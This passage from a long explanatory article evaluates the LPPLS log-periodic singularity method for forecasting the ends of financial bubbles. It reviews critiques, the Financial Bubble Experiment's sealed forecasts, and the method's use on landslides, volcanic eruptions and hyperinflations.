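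The start of the window is another arbitrary choice, because nobody knows exactly when a bubble began. Sornette's group therefore fits many windows that end on the same day and start on different ones. *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble* (Sornette, Demos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the LPPLS confidence indicator, which is the share of windows whose fits pass all the filters. Gerlach and colleagues calculate it separately for short, medium and long windows. The 521 long windows range from 200 to 720 days. If 417 of them pass, the indicator for long windows is 0.8.

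An indicator of 0.8 means that the pattern appears for most choices of starting date, not that a crash has an 80% chance. Since the windows share much of their data, a chance pattern in recent prices can affect them all. The indicator also doesn't give a date for the end of the bubble.

### From many fits to a range of dates

To get a date, Gerlach and colleagues cluster the t_c values from the accepted fits and treat each cluster as a scenario. With Bitcoin prices up to 28 March 2013, 101 fits gave an end date about 14 days later and 25 gave one about 262 days later. The price peaked on 9 April. Gerlach and colleagues treat each cluster's share of the fits, 80% and 20%, as a rough probability, although the fits use overlapping windows of data.

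Filimonov and colleagues calculate a range of dates for each window, keeping every date whose modified profile likelihood is more than 5% of the highest value. This range is a likelihood interval, and they don't claim that it will contain the true date in any fixed share of cases. The calculation treats each day's error as independent, but in the original model random shocks to the price accumulate. *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (Lin, Ren and Sornette, 2009) changes the model so that the price tends to return to the curve, which makes least-squares fitting easier to justify.

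At the peak of the Shanghai bubble on 12 June 2015, the modified profile likelihood slightly favours 18 June over the early-July date that the ordinary profile likelihood ranks best. The June solution has an ω of 5.85, so a strict lower limit of 6 would reject it, even though the plausible values of ω run from 5.47 to 6.07. Filimonov and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting a fit only if its whole range of plausible values lies outside the limits.

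Those results came from a single 180-day window. Fits to windows of up to 160 days dated the end of the bubble to about the day of the analysis, fits to windows of 180 to 350 days dated it either 20–30 or 60–90 days later, and longer windows gave no stable date. When Filimonov and colleagues tried the method on an artificial bubble that followed the formula, the dates from different windows converged on the correct one as it approached. They suspect that the dates differ between windows in real markets because the formula only approximates price behavior.

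### Does the theory support the formula?

In the model, rational traders all know t_c but gain nothing by selling before it, because the date of the crash is random and the rising price compensates them exactly for the risk. This explanation is consistent, but the crash risk in it comes from outside the rational part of the market, and the price only responds to that risk. The derivation leaves out the familiar story of a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. Johansen and colleagues briefly try a version in which a higher price makes the risk grow faster, and it produces a different curve, on which the price becomes infinite.

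Brée and Joseph noticed that many published fits slope downwards at times. An actual price can fall by chance during a bubble, but the fitted curve represents the expected price, which in the model can't fall before a crash. Brée and Joseph therefore concluded that the model's mechanism could not explain many of these bubbles. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (2011), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues call this point "well taken and convincing", but suggest that there may be two kinds of bubble, one that obeys the no-profit condition and one that does not. This keeps the formula but gives up its derivation for the second kind, so the model no longer explains why the growth rate in those bubbles should head for infinity at t_c.

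Brée and Joseph also objected that many different parameter values fit the same prices almost equally well. Sornette and colleagues agree, but argue that a careful search can handle this problem, and they support this with a test on artificial data. Their artificial bubbles had 60 days left to run, and the estimates of t_c were on average four days early, with a standard deviation of 20 days. The test was generous to the method, because the trend in the artificial price rises 39-fold in 240 days, far faster than in any ordinary stock-market bubble. The oscillations are also nearly three times as large as Graf von Bothmer and Meister's limit allows, although the paper reporting the test lists that limit among the basic filters.

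Sornette and colleagues say their model covers only crashes that grow out of a bubble and can't anticipate those that outside news sets off. They say that about two-thirds of crashes grow out of bubbles. But of 49 exceptional price falls across many markets, they count 25 that followed bubbles and 22 that came from outside events. For the major stock indices alone, 19 of 31 followed bubbles, which is closer to two-thirds.

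The oscillations have the weakest theoretical support. Sornette and colleagues offer two possible causes, a hierarchy of small and large traders, and a delayed competition between investors who respond to an asset's value and those who respond to its price momentum. Neither fixes ω in advance. The accepted range of 6 to 13 allows each cycle to be 1.6 to 2.9 times as long as the next, and Johansen and colleagues' fits gave a ratio of about 2.0 for the 1987 crash and 3.5 for 1929. The imitation model doesn't supply m either. On the simple grid, the market's sensitivity to a small push grows as 1/(t_c − t)^(7/4), and if the crash risk grew that fast, the price would be infinite at t_c. Johansen and colleagues avoid this by assuming only that the risk follows the same type of curve, with a different exponent.

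The philosophers Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, accept that the analogy with physics is only partial, because crashes do not share exactly the same exponents in the way that physical systems as different as magnets and fluids can near a critical point. They still defend the model as an explanation of how local imitation can make a market crash without any outside cause. That explanation could be right even if no formula can date the crash, because it requires only that the risk build up, while the date depends on the exact curve the risk follows.

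## How good is the forecasting record of Sornette's method?

Sornette's group has made some very good forecasts, including the recovery of Japanese share prices in 1999 and the turn in American house prices in 2006. It has also predicted falls that did not happen, and it began its most careful test, the Financial Bubble Experiment, without defining what would count as success.

Most of the bubbles in the group's papers don't count toward this record, because researchers fitted them after the crash. For example, Gerlach and colleagues calculated end dates for the Bitcoin bubble of April 2013 five years later. By then they knew which bubbles had burst, and experience with past bubbles had shaped their filters. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) admit in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* that researchers in the field constantly adjust their procedures, and argue that only advance forecasts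 escape the resulting bias.

### Forecasts made in advance

| Published | Market | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Nikkei share index | about 20,500 a year later, a rise of about 50% | up 49.5% by 3 February 2000 |
| August 2002 | S&P 500 | a modest rise, then a renewed decline, up to summer 2004 | about a quarter higher by mid-2004 |
| 2003 | British house prices | bubble could burst before the end of 2003 | kept rising until 2007 |
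| 2005 | US house prices | turning point around mid-2006 | peaked around mid-2006 |
| June 2008 | Oil | peak around mid-2008 | peaked in July 2008 |
| 10 July 2009 | Shanghai Composite | end between 17 and 27 July, with 60% probability | peaked on 4 August, then fell by more than a fifth |
| June 2015 | Shanghai Composite | bubble, flagged while prices were still rising | peaked on 12 June, then crashed |

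Wei-Xing Zhou and Sornette made the housing forecasts. In 2003 they found a bubble in Britain and none in the United States, and they were wrong about when the British one would end. Two years later they did find an American bubble, and predicted that prices would turn in mid-2006. In *SSE Composite Index Bubble* (2009), the mathematician John Baez asks whether that prediction counts as a success. It should, because they made it about a year ahead and prices turned at about that time.

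*Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese Stock Market Bubbles* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) lists the forecasts for American housing, oil, and Shanghai in 2007 and 2009 as successes. The Shanghai forecast of July 2009 is the easiest to check, because it gave narrow dates and a probability. On 21 July, inside the forecast window, Baez noted that the bubble had not burst yet. The index peaked eight days after the window closed. New Scientist then ran the headline "Physicists successfully predict stock exchange plunge" (Baez, 2009, *SSE Composite Index Bubble II*).

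A 60% window should miss four times in ten, so this miss is no evidence against the method. An investor who sold in mid-July would also have been glad of the warning by the end of August. But the forecast was wrong about when the bubble would end. The group's definition of an ending makes such judgements harder. MIT Technology Review (2009) pointed out that in Sornette's sense a bubble can end without a crash, when growth merely stops being faster than exponential.

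In 2015 the group warned of the Shanghai bubble on its website and in its monthly report for June, before the bubble burst. Filimonov and colleagues calculated end dates for the bubble only afterwards, so only the warning counts as a forecast.

Another group of physicists used similar oscillations in *World stock market* (2009), with mixed results. They expected gold to turn at the end of November 2009, and it turned in the first days of December. They also expected a larger reversal in world share prices in February or March 2010, but American shares rose from early February until late April.

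### What one good forecast proves

The Nikkei forecast is the group's most impressive. In early January 1999 the index was at its lowest for 14 years, and on 25 January Johansen and Sornette published a curve forecasting a 50% rise within a year. Their *Evaluation of the Quantitative Prediction of a Trend Reversal* reports that the index rose by that much and stayed close to the curve. The rise ended in early 2000, which Sornette's later *Critical Market Crashes* says the curve had also forecast.

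This forecast described what the group calls an anti-bubble, a long decline after a peak, with oscillations that slow down instead of speeding up. Its t_c was 31 December 1989, when the Nikkei reached its record high, so Johansen and Sornette already knew the date and were not forecasting a singularity. They fitted ten other numbers to nine years of prices. The forecast's success supports the idea that markets sometimes oscillate in this way, but not the claim that anyone can date a future t_c.

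Johansen and Sornette accept that a single case carries almost no weight in standard statistics, so they used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. They assumed a 95% chance of the reversal if their model was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong. The success then multiplies the model's odds of being right by 95/5, or 19, so someone who had given it a 50% chance of being right should now be 95% sure of it.

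They based the 5% on the economic pessimism of the time. In a Reuters poll of thirty economists in October 1998, only two expected the Japanese economy to grow that fiscal year. The poll was about the economy, not share prices, which already reflected the bad news. Still, 5% is reasonable for a rise this large, because an index that moves at random by a typical 25% a year gains half or more in about one year in twenty.

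The calculation is wrong if it leaves out other forecasts. With the same percentages, a failed forecast divides the odds by 19, so one failure cancels one success. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, by Laloux, Potters and colleagues, disclosed a failure that Sornette's group had not reported. In May 1995 Sornette told Jean-Pierre Aguilar, a co-author of the paper, that a log-periodic analysis pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of the month. Aguilar's investment firm bought $1 million of put options, which pay out when prices fall. The crash did not happen, and the firm avoided a loss only by carefully trading out of the position.

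Sornette and his co-authors later reported a winning bet, which paid five to one, on a fall in share prices in October 1997. They did not mention the bond forecast. Laloux and colleagues object that one success in at least two attempts proves nothing, and that readers had heard only about the success. They do not claim that one failure refutes the method.

Sornette and Zhou's public forecast for American shares failed. At the end of August 2002, they fitted an anti-bubble to the S&P 500 and predicted that its decline would resume after a modest rise. Johansen, Sornette's co-author on the Nikkei forecast, objected that they had less than three years of data, compared with nine for Japan. Sornette and Zhou replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that the two cases did not differ in any important way, and asked readers to judge the forecast over the whole period to summer 2004. By then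 the index was well above its level at the time of the forecast, and Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* counts the forecast as wrong.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009 Sornette's group, the Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich, began an experiment to end the suspicion that it published only its successes. It wrote each forecast in a document, which it kept secret to avoid legal trouble and to keep the forecast from influencing the market. It then published the document's hash, a string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the group could not rewrite a forecast later without being detected. It promised to release all the documents six months after the experiment began, whether the forecasts had succeeded or failed.

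The two hypotheses were that bubbles can be diagnosed before they end and that their ends can be dated with a reliability "better than chance (which remains to be quantified)".

The group scanned thousands of price series every week, fitted the LPPLS formula to many stretches of each series, and picked the assets with the strongest patterns. To get a range of end dates, it also refitted the formula to artificial series made by reshuffling the errors of the original fits. It used the middle 60% and the middle 90% of all the resulting dates as its forecast windows.

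The strength of the pattern varied a lot even among the chosen assets. For the Brazilian share index, 69 of 212 windows passed the filters, but for a European corporate bond index only 11 of 619 did. The group opened its first four forecasts on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct–17 Dec 2009 | growth stopped in the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after it |
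| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009–9 Feb 2010 | growth had slowed 1–2 months before publication |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009–7 Sep 2010 | 13% fall over 68 days, starting in the window |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009–9 Apr 2010 | 12% fall over 32 days, then a strong rebound |

The university's announcement, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reported that all four assets had gone through a clear change of regime within the window or shortly before it. In its more cautious detailed results, Sornette's team counted Brazil and gold as successes, acknowledged that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast, and called cotton a partial success or failure because its bubble still seemed to be growing.

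The team had not defined a successful forecast in advance, although it acknowledged that this would have been better. Once the prices were known, it looked at the largest fall since the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. With three measures and no thresholds, almost any pause in a rising price can look like the end of a bubble.

Falls of 11% to 13% are also ordinary. If a price moves at random by 1% a day, with no trend, its largest fall over six months averages about 12%. The bond index fell by at most 0.7%, and its "change of regime" was a slowdown in growth from 20% a year to 9%.

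The windows were also wide. Gold's 90% window covered the whole experiment and extended to September, even though the group said it kept only end dates within six months. If each asset had exactly one turning point, on a random day between the forecast and the evaluation, about two of the four turning points would have fallen inside their 60% windows by chance. The group claimed two clear hits and one partial hit.

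In the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) used prices up to 12 May 2010 to identify seven bubbles and gave dates for the end of four. Their 60% window for the end of the bubble in the Nasdaq share index ran from 5 July to 12 August. The index had peaked on 23 April, before the forecast, and fell 17% to a low on 2 July, so it was just starting to recover when the window opened.

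The third round was much larger. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and forecast when 25 of them would end. Six months later they scored each forecast 1, 0 or −1, and called the scores "somewhat subjective". For whether the asset was in a bubble, 24 of the 27 scored 1 and none scored −1. For the date, at least 15 of the 25 scored 1 and at least three scored −1.

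This result is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts were far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, because markets around the world fell together. Most of the successes therefore amount to one success, and the fall was already under way around the time the hash went online on 12 November. Of four assets without such a correction, the network company F5 scored 1 for its date, the Jakarta share index 0, and Starbucks and United Rentals −1.

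Some of the scores are generous too. The cotton forecast got a 1 for its date, with a 60% window of 12 to 13 November. The price fell that month but then rose to a record of more than $2 a pound in March 2011, well above its November high. The group published the scores two months after that record.

The group had reason to test such modest movements, because great bubbles end only once or twice a decade and an experiment limited to them would take longer than an academic career. Sealing the documents also prevented anyone from altering or dropping a forecast, as intended. The experiment would have been far more informative if the group had written a rule for success into each document before sealing it.

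### Does the method detect bubbles?

Sornette defines a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth, so a good fit to accelerating prices detects one almost by definition. Investors learn something new from the method only if crashes are more likely after the pattern appears.

Some systematic searches suggest that log-periodic patterns do help predict crashes. Graf von Bothmer and Meister fitted a log-periodic curve to every window of 750 trading days in the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. Chang and Feigenbaum (2004) report in *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that when the fit matched a selected profile, the chance of a crash within a year was 54.1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data and one crash can turn about 250 consecutive windows into successes.

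Counting separate alarms gives a weaker result. Lin, Ren and Sornette reported that their version of the method raised five alarms for the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008, all before "well-known crashes". Brée, Challet and Peirano (2013), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, checked this against a fixed definition of a crash, a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks. Twelve crashes met the definition. Only two of the five alarms, those of 1987 and 1998, matched one of them, so by this standard the method missed ten crashes and raised three false alarms. Lin and colleagues could object that many of the missed crashes came from outside events, which the theory doesn't cover, but that wouldn't excuse the false alarms.

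Statisticians have also asked whether the oscillations exist. Each day's price contains all the earlier shocks, so a flexible curve can fit even a random path very well. Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, avoided this problem by testing the daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987, which should also oscillate if the theory is right. The oscillations were statistically significant in the full data, but not when the last year before the crash was left out.

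Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that it is naive to study a singularity after removing the data closest to it. They said their forecasts had always used data ending within a few months of the critical date, and that they would not have made one so far ahead of it. They also conceded that they had never stated a precise method for predicting crashes. Feigenbaum answered in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that the remaining data, from 1980 to 1986, covered most of the period in which the oscillations were supposed to occur.

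Sornette and Johansen are right that, mathematically, the last points carry most of the information about t_c. But this limits the method, because somebody in the middle of a bubble doesn't know whether the data end three or fifteen months before the singularity, and so can't use a pattern that becomes visible only in the last year to work out how much time is left.

Chang and Feigenbaum then compared the bubble model with one that has no log-periodic pattern, using S&P 500 data from 1983 to 1987. They calculated how probable the observed daily returns were under each model, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This averaging avoids rewarding a model with many parameters for fitting well at one lucky combination of values. They tried two sets of starting assumptions about the parameters, one broad and one concentrated around the values that log-periodic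 researchers favour, and measured time in both calendar days and trading days. The returns were more probable under the model without the pattern in all four cases, and by a large margin when the favoured values were used.

When they also included each model's probability of a crash on each day, the bubble model did better under the broad assumptions, because it made a crash on 19 October 1987 much more likely. So the data gave some support to a rising risk of a crash, but none to the oscillations. Nearly five years of prices barely changed the initial beliefs about the oscillations' frequency, size and phase.

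Sornette's group disputed this result. Chang and Feigenbaum had assumed that every shock changes the price permanently. The group instead assumed that the price drifts back towards the curve, and a similar Bayesian test then strongly favoured the bubble model. The test's result therefore depends on an assumption about noise that is hard to check with a few years of data. Chang and Feigenbaum left open the possibility that log-periodic patterns signal crashes for some reason the theory doesn't explain.

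### Can it date the end?

Even if the LPPLS formula were exactly right, the date would be hard to estimate. Brée and colleagues call the formula "sloppy", a technical term for models in which large changes to some combinations of parameters barely affect the squared error, while small changes to others make the fit much worse. Very different sets of parameters can therefore fit the data almost equally well.

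They measured the shape of this valley for the Hong Kong share index, using the 834 days before the crash of 1987 and starting the search for the best fit from 20,000 different points. The error curved more than a billion times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest one. The flattest directions combined t_c mainly with the phase of the oscillations, so a later date can make up for a shift in phase. (The exact ratio means little, because it depends on the units. Measuring t_c in years instead of days would make the error curve tens of thousands of times more sharply along it.)

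Brée and colleagues' simulation is stronger evidence. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with noise like that of the fit to the 1987 crash, and estimated t_c in each. They chose that crash because the formula fits it better than others. The average estimate settled on the correct date about 60 trading days before it. But an investor has only one series, and the typical error for a single series was about half the time left. With 60 days to go, the standard deviation is about 30 days, so a range of two standard deviations on either side runs from today to 120 days ahead.

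The Shanghai window of July 2009 was centred 12 days ahead. Half of that is 6 days, so in this best case a 60% window would extend about 5 days to either side. The actual window was about that wide, so it didn't allow for the possibility that Shanghai prices weren't following the formula.

Brée and colleagues also doubt the usual way of making such windows, which is to refit the formula with different starting and ending days and collect the dates. The dates spread out because t_c is sloppy, but their spread may not match the true uncertainty. Brée and colleagues also found that leaving the oscillations out of the fit makes the estimated end date only slightly less precise. This counts against Sornette and Johansen's argument that the oscillations improve the date significantly because the fit can "lock-in" on them.

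Sornette's own group has since reached a similar conclusion about dates. Demos and Sornette (2017), in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*, tested the formula on artificial and real bubbles and found that it dates a bubble's beginning much more precisely than its end. This is because the end has to be extrapolated, while the beginning lies within the data, where ordinary growth gives way to acceleration.

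Laloux and colleagues use a simple example to show that a pattern can correctly predict the next step and still be wrong about the singularity. Between 1994 and August 1997, the S&P 500 had four prominent lows, separated by 403, 182 and 97 days. Each gap was about half the one before, so the next low should have come after about 48 days. It came after 44, in the sharp fall of October 1997. If the gaps had kept shrinking toward a singularity, another low would have come about 20 days later and one more about 9 days after that. Neither appeared, and about a month after the October fall the index reached a new high.

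Sornette told Swissinfo that if investors can diagnose a bubble while it lasts, predicting its end "might be secondary". The economist Silvio Borner replied in the same article that someone who bets against a real bubble at the wrong time can still lose everything. Borner is right about short sellers, but an investor deciding whether to hold fewer shares, or a regulator worried about bank loans, could use a warning without a date. That warning would be justified if the pattern showed only that a crash was more likely than usual.

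### Does it beat a simpler rule?

Crashes often follow steep rises, so any method that raises an alarm after a steep rise will have some successes. LPPLS has to do better than a simple rule, such as raising an alarm whenever a market has doubled in two years, when both methods' alarms cover the same total amount of time. The Financial Bubble Experiment did not make this comparison.

In *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010), Sornette's group tried to predict rebounds after accelerating declines. The paper scores the alarms with an error diagram, which plots the share of events missed against the share of time spent under alarm. Random alarms that cover 20% of the time miss about 80% of events, so a useful method must miss fewer. The paper reports highly significant results on data not used to build the method. That is good evidence that the alarms beat chance,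 but a rule that only looked for steep falls might do so too.

*Renormalization Group Analysis of the 2000-2002 anti-bubble in the US S&P 500* tested the anti-bubble curve by fitting it to past data as if in real time. The curve predicted the direction of the S&P 500 correctly 53% of the time over one day and more than 90% of the time over periods longer than 120 days. The paper explains that the high figure only reflects the falling market, so predicting a fall every time would have been about as accurate.

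Laloux and colleagues compared a related method, from a different group of physicists, with the simplest forecast, that next month's price will equal this month's. For the S&P 500 from 1990 to early 1998, the average error was 2.8% for the simple forecast and between 5.8% and 12.3% for the physicists' method, depending on how many past months it used.

Critics also ask why Sornette isn't rich. MIT Technology Review thought that he and his colleagues ought to be if they had bet on their forecasts, and Borner advised anyone who could really predict bubbles to become the richest man in the world instead of a professor. The criticism is a little unfair, because in the theory nobody can profit on average from knowing t_c. But then steady profits from LPPLS forecasts would contradict the argument from which Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette derived the formula.

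The record also needs an explicit baseline because the Observatory watches so many markets. By 2014, according to Sornette and Cauwels, it was monitoring tens of thousands of assets every day. When Johansen and colleagues fitted random price series, about 7% gave parameters like those before real crashes. At that rate, 10,000 markets without any bubble would produce around 700 false patterns. Stricter filters remove many of them, but with so many candidates, some alarms will precede crashes by luck. A fair record has to count every alarm, including those that no crash followed.

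Recent work adds more inputs to the method without settling this question. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of ways to test for a bubble in AI, describes a 2025 system by Cao and colleagues that feeds LPPL labels, the mood of news and a measure of hype into a neural network. According to the review, this approach is promising because hype affects how investors value AI companies, but the labels may be unreliable and the system may be overfitted to past data. If the LPPL formula decides which periods the network learns to call bubbles, the network can reproduce the formula's mistakes.

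### Forecasts for AI shares

There seems to be no published LPPLS forecast from 2025 or 2026 that dates the end of the AI boom, though the boom would be an obvious test of the method. The review of AI-bubble tests presents the model as a theory of rising crash risk, which does not determine when a crash will happen.

*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) instead uses tests that economists developed to detect explosive prices as they happen. It applies them to Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla, whose share prices multiplied between 2020 and 2025 while the Nasdaq index roughly doubled. The tests check whether a price has been growing explosively or wandering at random, and they date the start and end of each explosive episode from the data. The standard tests assume constant volatility, so the paper adapts them to shares whose calm and turbulent periods come in clusters. The tests can detect the end of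 an episode only once that end has begun, so they avoid the extrapolation that makes t_c so uncertain but give investors no date in advance.

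## Have singularity dates worked for landslides, volcanoes and hyperinflations?

A singularity date is easiest to judge when the process ends in an unmistakable event. A landslide happens on a clear date, whereas a bubble may end with prices only growing more slowly. Landslides, eruptions and hyperinflations therefore give singularity dates their best chance of working as forecasts. Engineers have used these dates successfully in mines, and two Argentine researchers calculated a date within months of the end of Zimbabwe's currency. However, most of the other successes come from fits made after the event, and many of the accurate dates appeared only in the last days before it.

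### Extending a line to zero

Rock under a steady load can creep for years, then speed up and break as small cracks join into larger ones. In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a law for this acceleration. If v is the rate of movement, or the number of small earthquakes per day, then

dv/dt = a·v^(1+b)

This is the growth law applied to a rate. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (2011), Bell, Naylor and colleagues report that b is usually between 0 and 1 and often close to 1. When b is 1, engineers can plot 1/v against time and extend the straight line to zero, as Yakovenko did for population. They call this the inverse-rate or inverse-velocity method.

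Suppose that instruments on a slope record these velocities:

| Day | Velocity (mm per day) | 1/velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The last column falls by 0.1 every ten days, so it will reach zero on day 50. The slope should be moving at 10 mm a day on day 40 and 100 mm a day on day 49. No slope moves infinitely fast, but the engineer expects this one to collapse around day 50. If b were ½ instead of 1, the time left on day 30 would be 40 days instead of 20.

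Noise in the velocity measurements makes the predicted date too early. Suppose each measurement is equally likely to be 1 mm a day too high or too low. On day 0 the instrument shows 1 or 3, so the inverse is 1 or 0.33, which averages 0.67 instead of 0.5. On day 30 it shows 4 or 6, and the inverse averages 0.21, close to the correct 0.2. The errors raise the start of the line much more than its end, so a line fitted to the averages is too steep and reaches zero on about day 43, a week early.

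Bell and colleagues found this bias in 200 simulated records of a material that fails on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the inverse-rate method gave too early a date for every record. They recommend fitting the curve directly to the rates, using a statistical model suited to the type of data, such as one for random counts if the data are earthquakes. This removed nearly all the bias in their simulations and gave better dates in two experiments on sandstone.

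The new method did less well on a real volcano. For the earthquakes before Etna's eruption of September 1989, both methods gave dates that were too early, though the new one was closer. The inverse-rate method routinely gave an eruption date that had already passed. The tests were also easier than real forecasting, because Bell and colleagues fixed b in advance. For one of the sandstone samples, they set b using the complete record, which is only available after the rock breaks.

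### Slopes that fell and slopes that slowed down

The best evidence for the method comes from open-pit mines. In *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, Rose and Hungr report that it predicted three large slope failures, the largest involving 18 million cubic metres of rock, between two weeks and three months ahead. That is enough warning to move people and machines, but we can't tell from three successes how often the method predicts the failure of a slope that then stays up.

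Predicted collapse dates for other slopes have typically been wrong by a few hours to several days. Long after the 1963 Vaiont landslide in Italy, *Towards Landslide Predictions* used a friction model to date the collapse to within about a day, from data ending up to 20 days before it. The study could not rule out that La Clapière, a French slope that slowed after 1988 instead of collapsing, had also been heading for a singularity until its sliding surface changed.

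Such reversals led to repeated evacuations below Veslemannen, an unstable slope in Norway. The slope sped up in late summer and autumn, when ice thawed and water entered the rock, and then slowed down again. Between 2014 and 2019 the authorities issued 16 red alarms, and the slope fell only after the sixteenth. The alarms relied on velocity thresholds and expert judgement, not on fitted singularities, but a curve fitted while the slope was speeding up would have the same problem.

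In *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, Lei and Sornette (2026) replayed the data from Veslemannen and two other slopes as if it were arriving in real time. They used the LPPLS model because its oscillations can represent movement that comes in bursts.

At Preonzo in Switzerland, the fitted dates were widely scattered in late April 2012 and became precise only on 14 May, the day before 210,000 cubic metres of rock came down. At Veslemannen in Norway, they settled near the correct date in the final weeks. At Stampa, also in Norway, some early forecasts had a narrow range but were centred just after the time of analysis, so the predicted collapse kept moving later. The dates were stable from 30 June 2023, and the first collapse came just after midnight on 1 July.

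Lei and Sornette therefore don't raise an alarm on the fitted date alone. Their warning levels depend mainly on whether large movements are becoming more common relative to small ones and whether velocities are too extreme to fit the slope's usual pattern. With these rules, the warning would have turned red six days before the collapse at Preonzo, about three weeks before at Veslemannen and the day before at Stampa. But at Veslemannen it would first have spent about nine months at orange, the second-highest level. All three slopes eventually collapsed, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on slopes that never do.

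People at Preonzo left in time because a simpler system gave a warning when the slope's velocity passed certain thresholds. The inverse-velocity method, applied to the movements since 2006, gives a collapse in 2012, which is the correct year, but a blog post published by the American Geophysical Union calls the result only an approximation.

The largest comparison so far is Lei and Sornette's *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes* (2025), which covers 109 past events. According to their summary, LPPLS, the model with oscillations, describes these events significantly better than a smooth power law does. This is good evidence that many materials fail in bursts, but much weaker evidence that the fitted dates are reliable, because all 109 cases ended in disaster and were analysed afterwards. The summary leaves forecasting to future work.

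### Eruptions

Most published eruption forecasts were also made in hindsight. *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data* (2018) collected their errors, measured as a fraction of the time to the eruption. The errors ranged from 0.2% for Redoubt in Alaska (1989–1990) to 36% for Pinatubo in the Philippines (1991). The paper warns that researchers may have been less likely to publish their failures, and concludes that real-time forecasting was "not yet a useful reality".

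Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) found in *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* that the method usually works better when a volcano's earthquakes accelerate in a single phase. If they accelerate, pause and accelerate again, an early fit can give a date for an eruption that doesn't come.

A proper test is now under way at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off the coast of Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. In November 2025, Lei, Sornette and colleagues began issuing sealed forecasts of the next eruption roughly once a month (*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, 2025). They fit the LPPLS model to the rise of the sea floor and the energy released by earthquakes. By 8 November 2026 they had sealed twelve, which they will open after the volcano erupts. They call the experiment the model's first use on live data before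 an eruption.

The experiment copies the Financial Bubble Experiment's use of sealed documents and shares its main weakness. Lei and colleagues plan to define a successful forecast only after opening the documents. They also allow themselves to adjust the model before the eruption, provided they document the changes. The twelve forecasts will at least show whether the predicted date stabilized or moved later every month.

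Forecasts based on the volcano's own history are a strong competitor to the new model. About seven months before the 2015 eruption, researchers predicted it with a one-year window, using how the sea floor had swelled before earlier eruptions and no singularity. Later forecasts of this kind failed because the volcano did not keep swelling at a steady rate.

### When money loses its value

Hyperinflation has a feedback similar to the one in breaking rock. In 1956 the economist Phillip Cagan described how expectations can sustain inflation. If people expect prices to rise as fast as they did last month, and sellers raise their prices accordingly, inflation continues at a constant rate and prices grow exponentially.

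*Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* (Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, 2003) added an overreaction to this model. People expect low inflation to stay low, but they expect high inflation to rise further. The inflation rate then follows the growth law and becomes infinite at t_c. If b is 1 or less, the price level also becomes infinite then.

The table combines their results with those from *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (Szybisz and Szybisz, 2008), which applied the same model to more countries and estimated margins of error.

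| Country | End of data | Fitted t_c | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Nov 1923 | 18 Dec 1923 | new currency in Nov 1923 |
| Greece | Oct 1944 | 2 Dec 1944 ± 13 days | new currency in Nov 1944 |
| Hungary | July 1946 | 3 Sept 1946 | new currency in summer 1946 |
| Yugoslavia | Jan 1994 | 10 Mar 1994 ± 4 days | currency reform in late Jan 1994 |
| Bolivia | 1985 | late 1986 | inflation slowed after 1985 |
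| Peru | 1990 | spring 1991 | inflation slowed after 1990 |
| Israel, Brazil, Nicaragua | 1985, 1994, 1991 | between 2020 and 2080 | inflation slowed after the data ended |
| Zimbabwe | 2007 | mid-2009 ± 9 months | currency suspended in Apr 2009 |

In each of the first four rows, the government replaced or reformed the currency a few weeks before t_c. Sornette and colleagues expect this order because a government has to act before prices become infinite, but the fits would have produced it anyway. The curve has no meaningful values after t_c, so a fit to data that run to the end of a hyperinflation must put t_c after the last data point. The margins of error apply to t_c, not to the date of the reform, which is why Yugoslavia's reform could come about six weeks before t_c even though the stated margin was four days.

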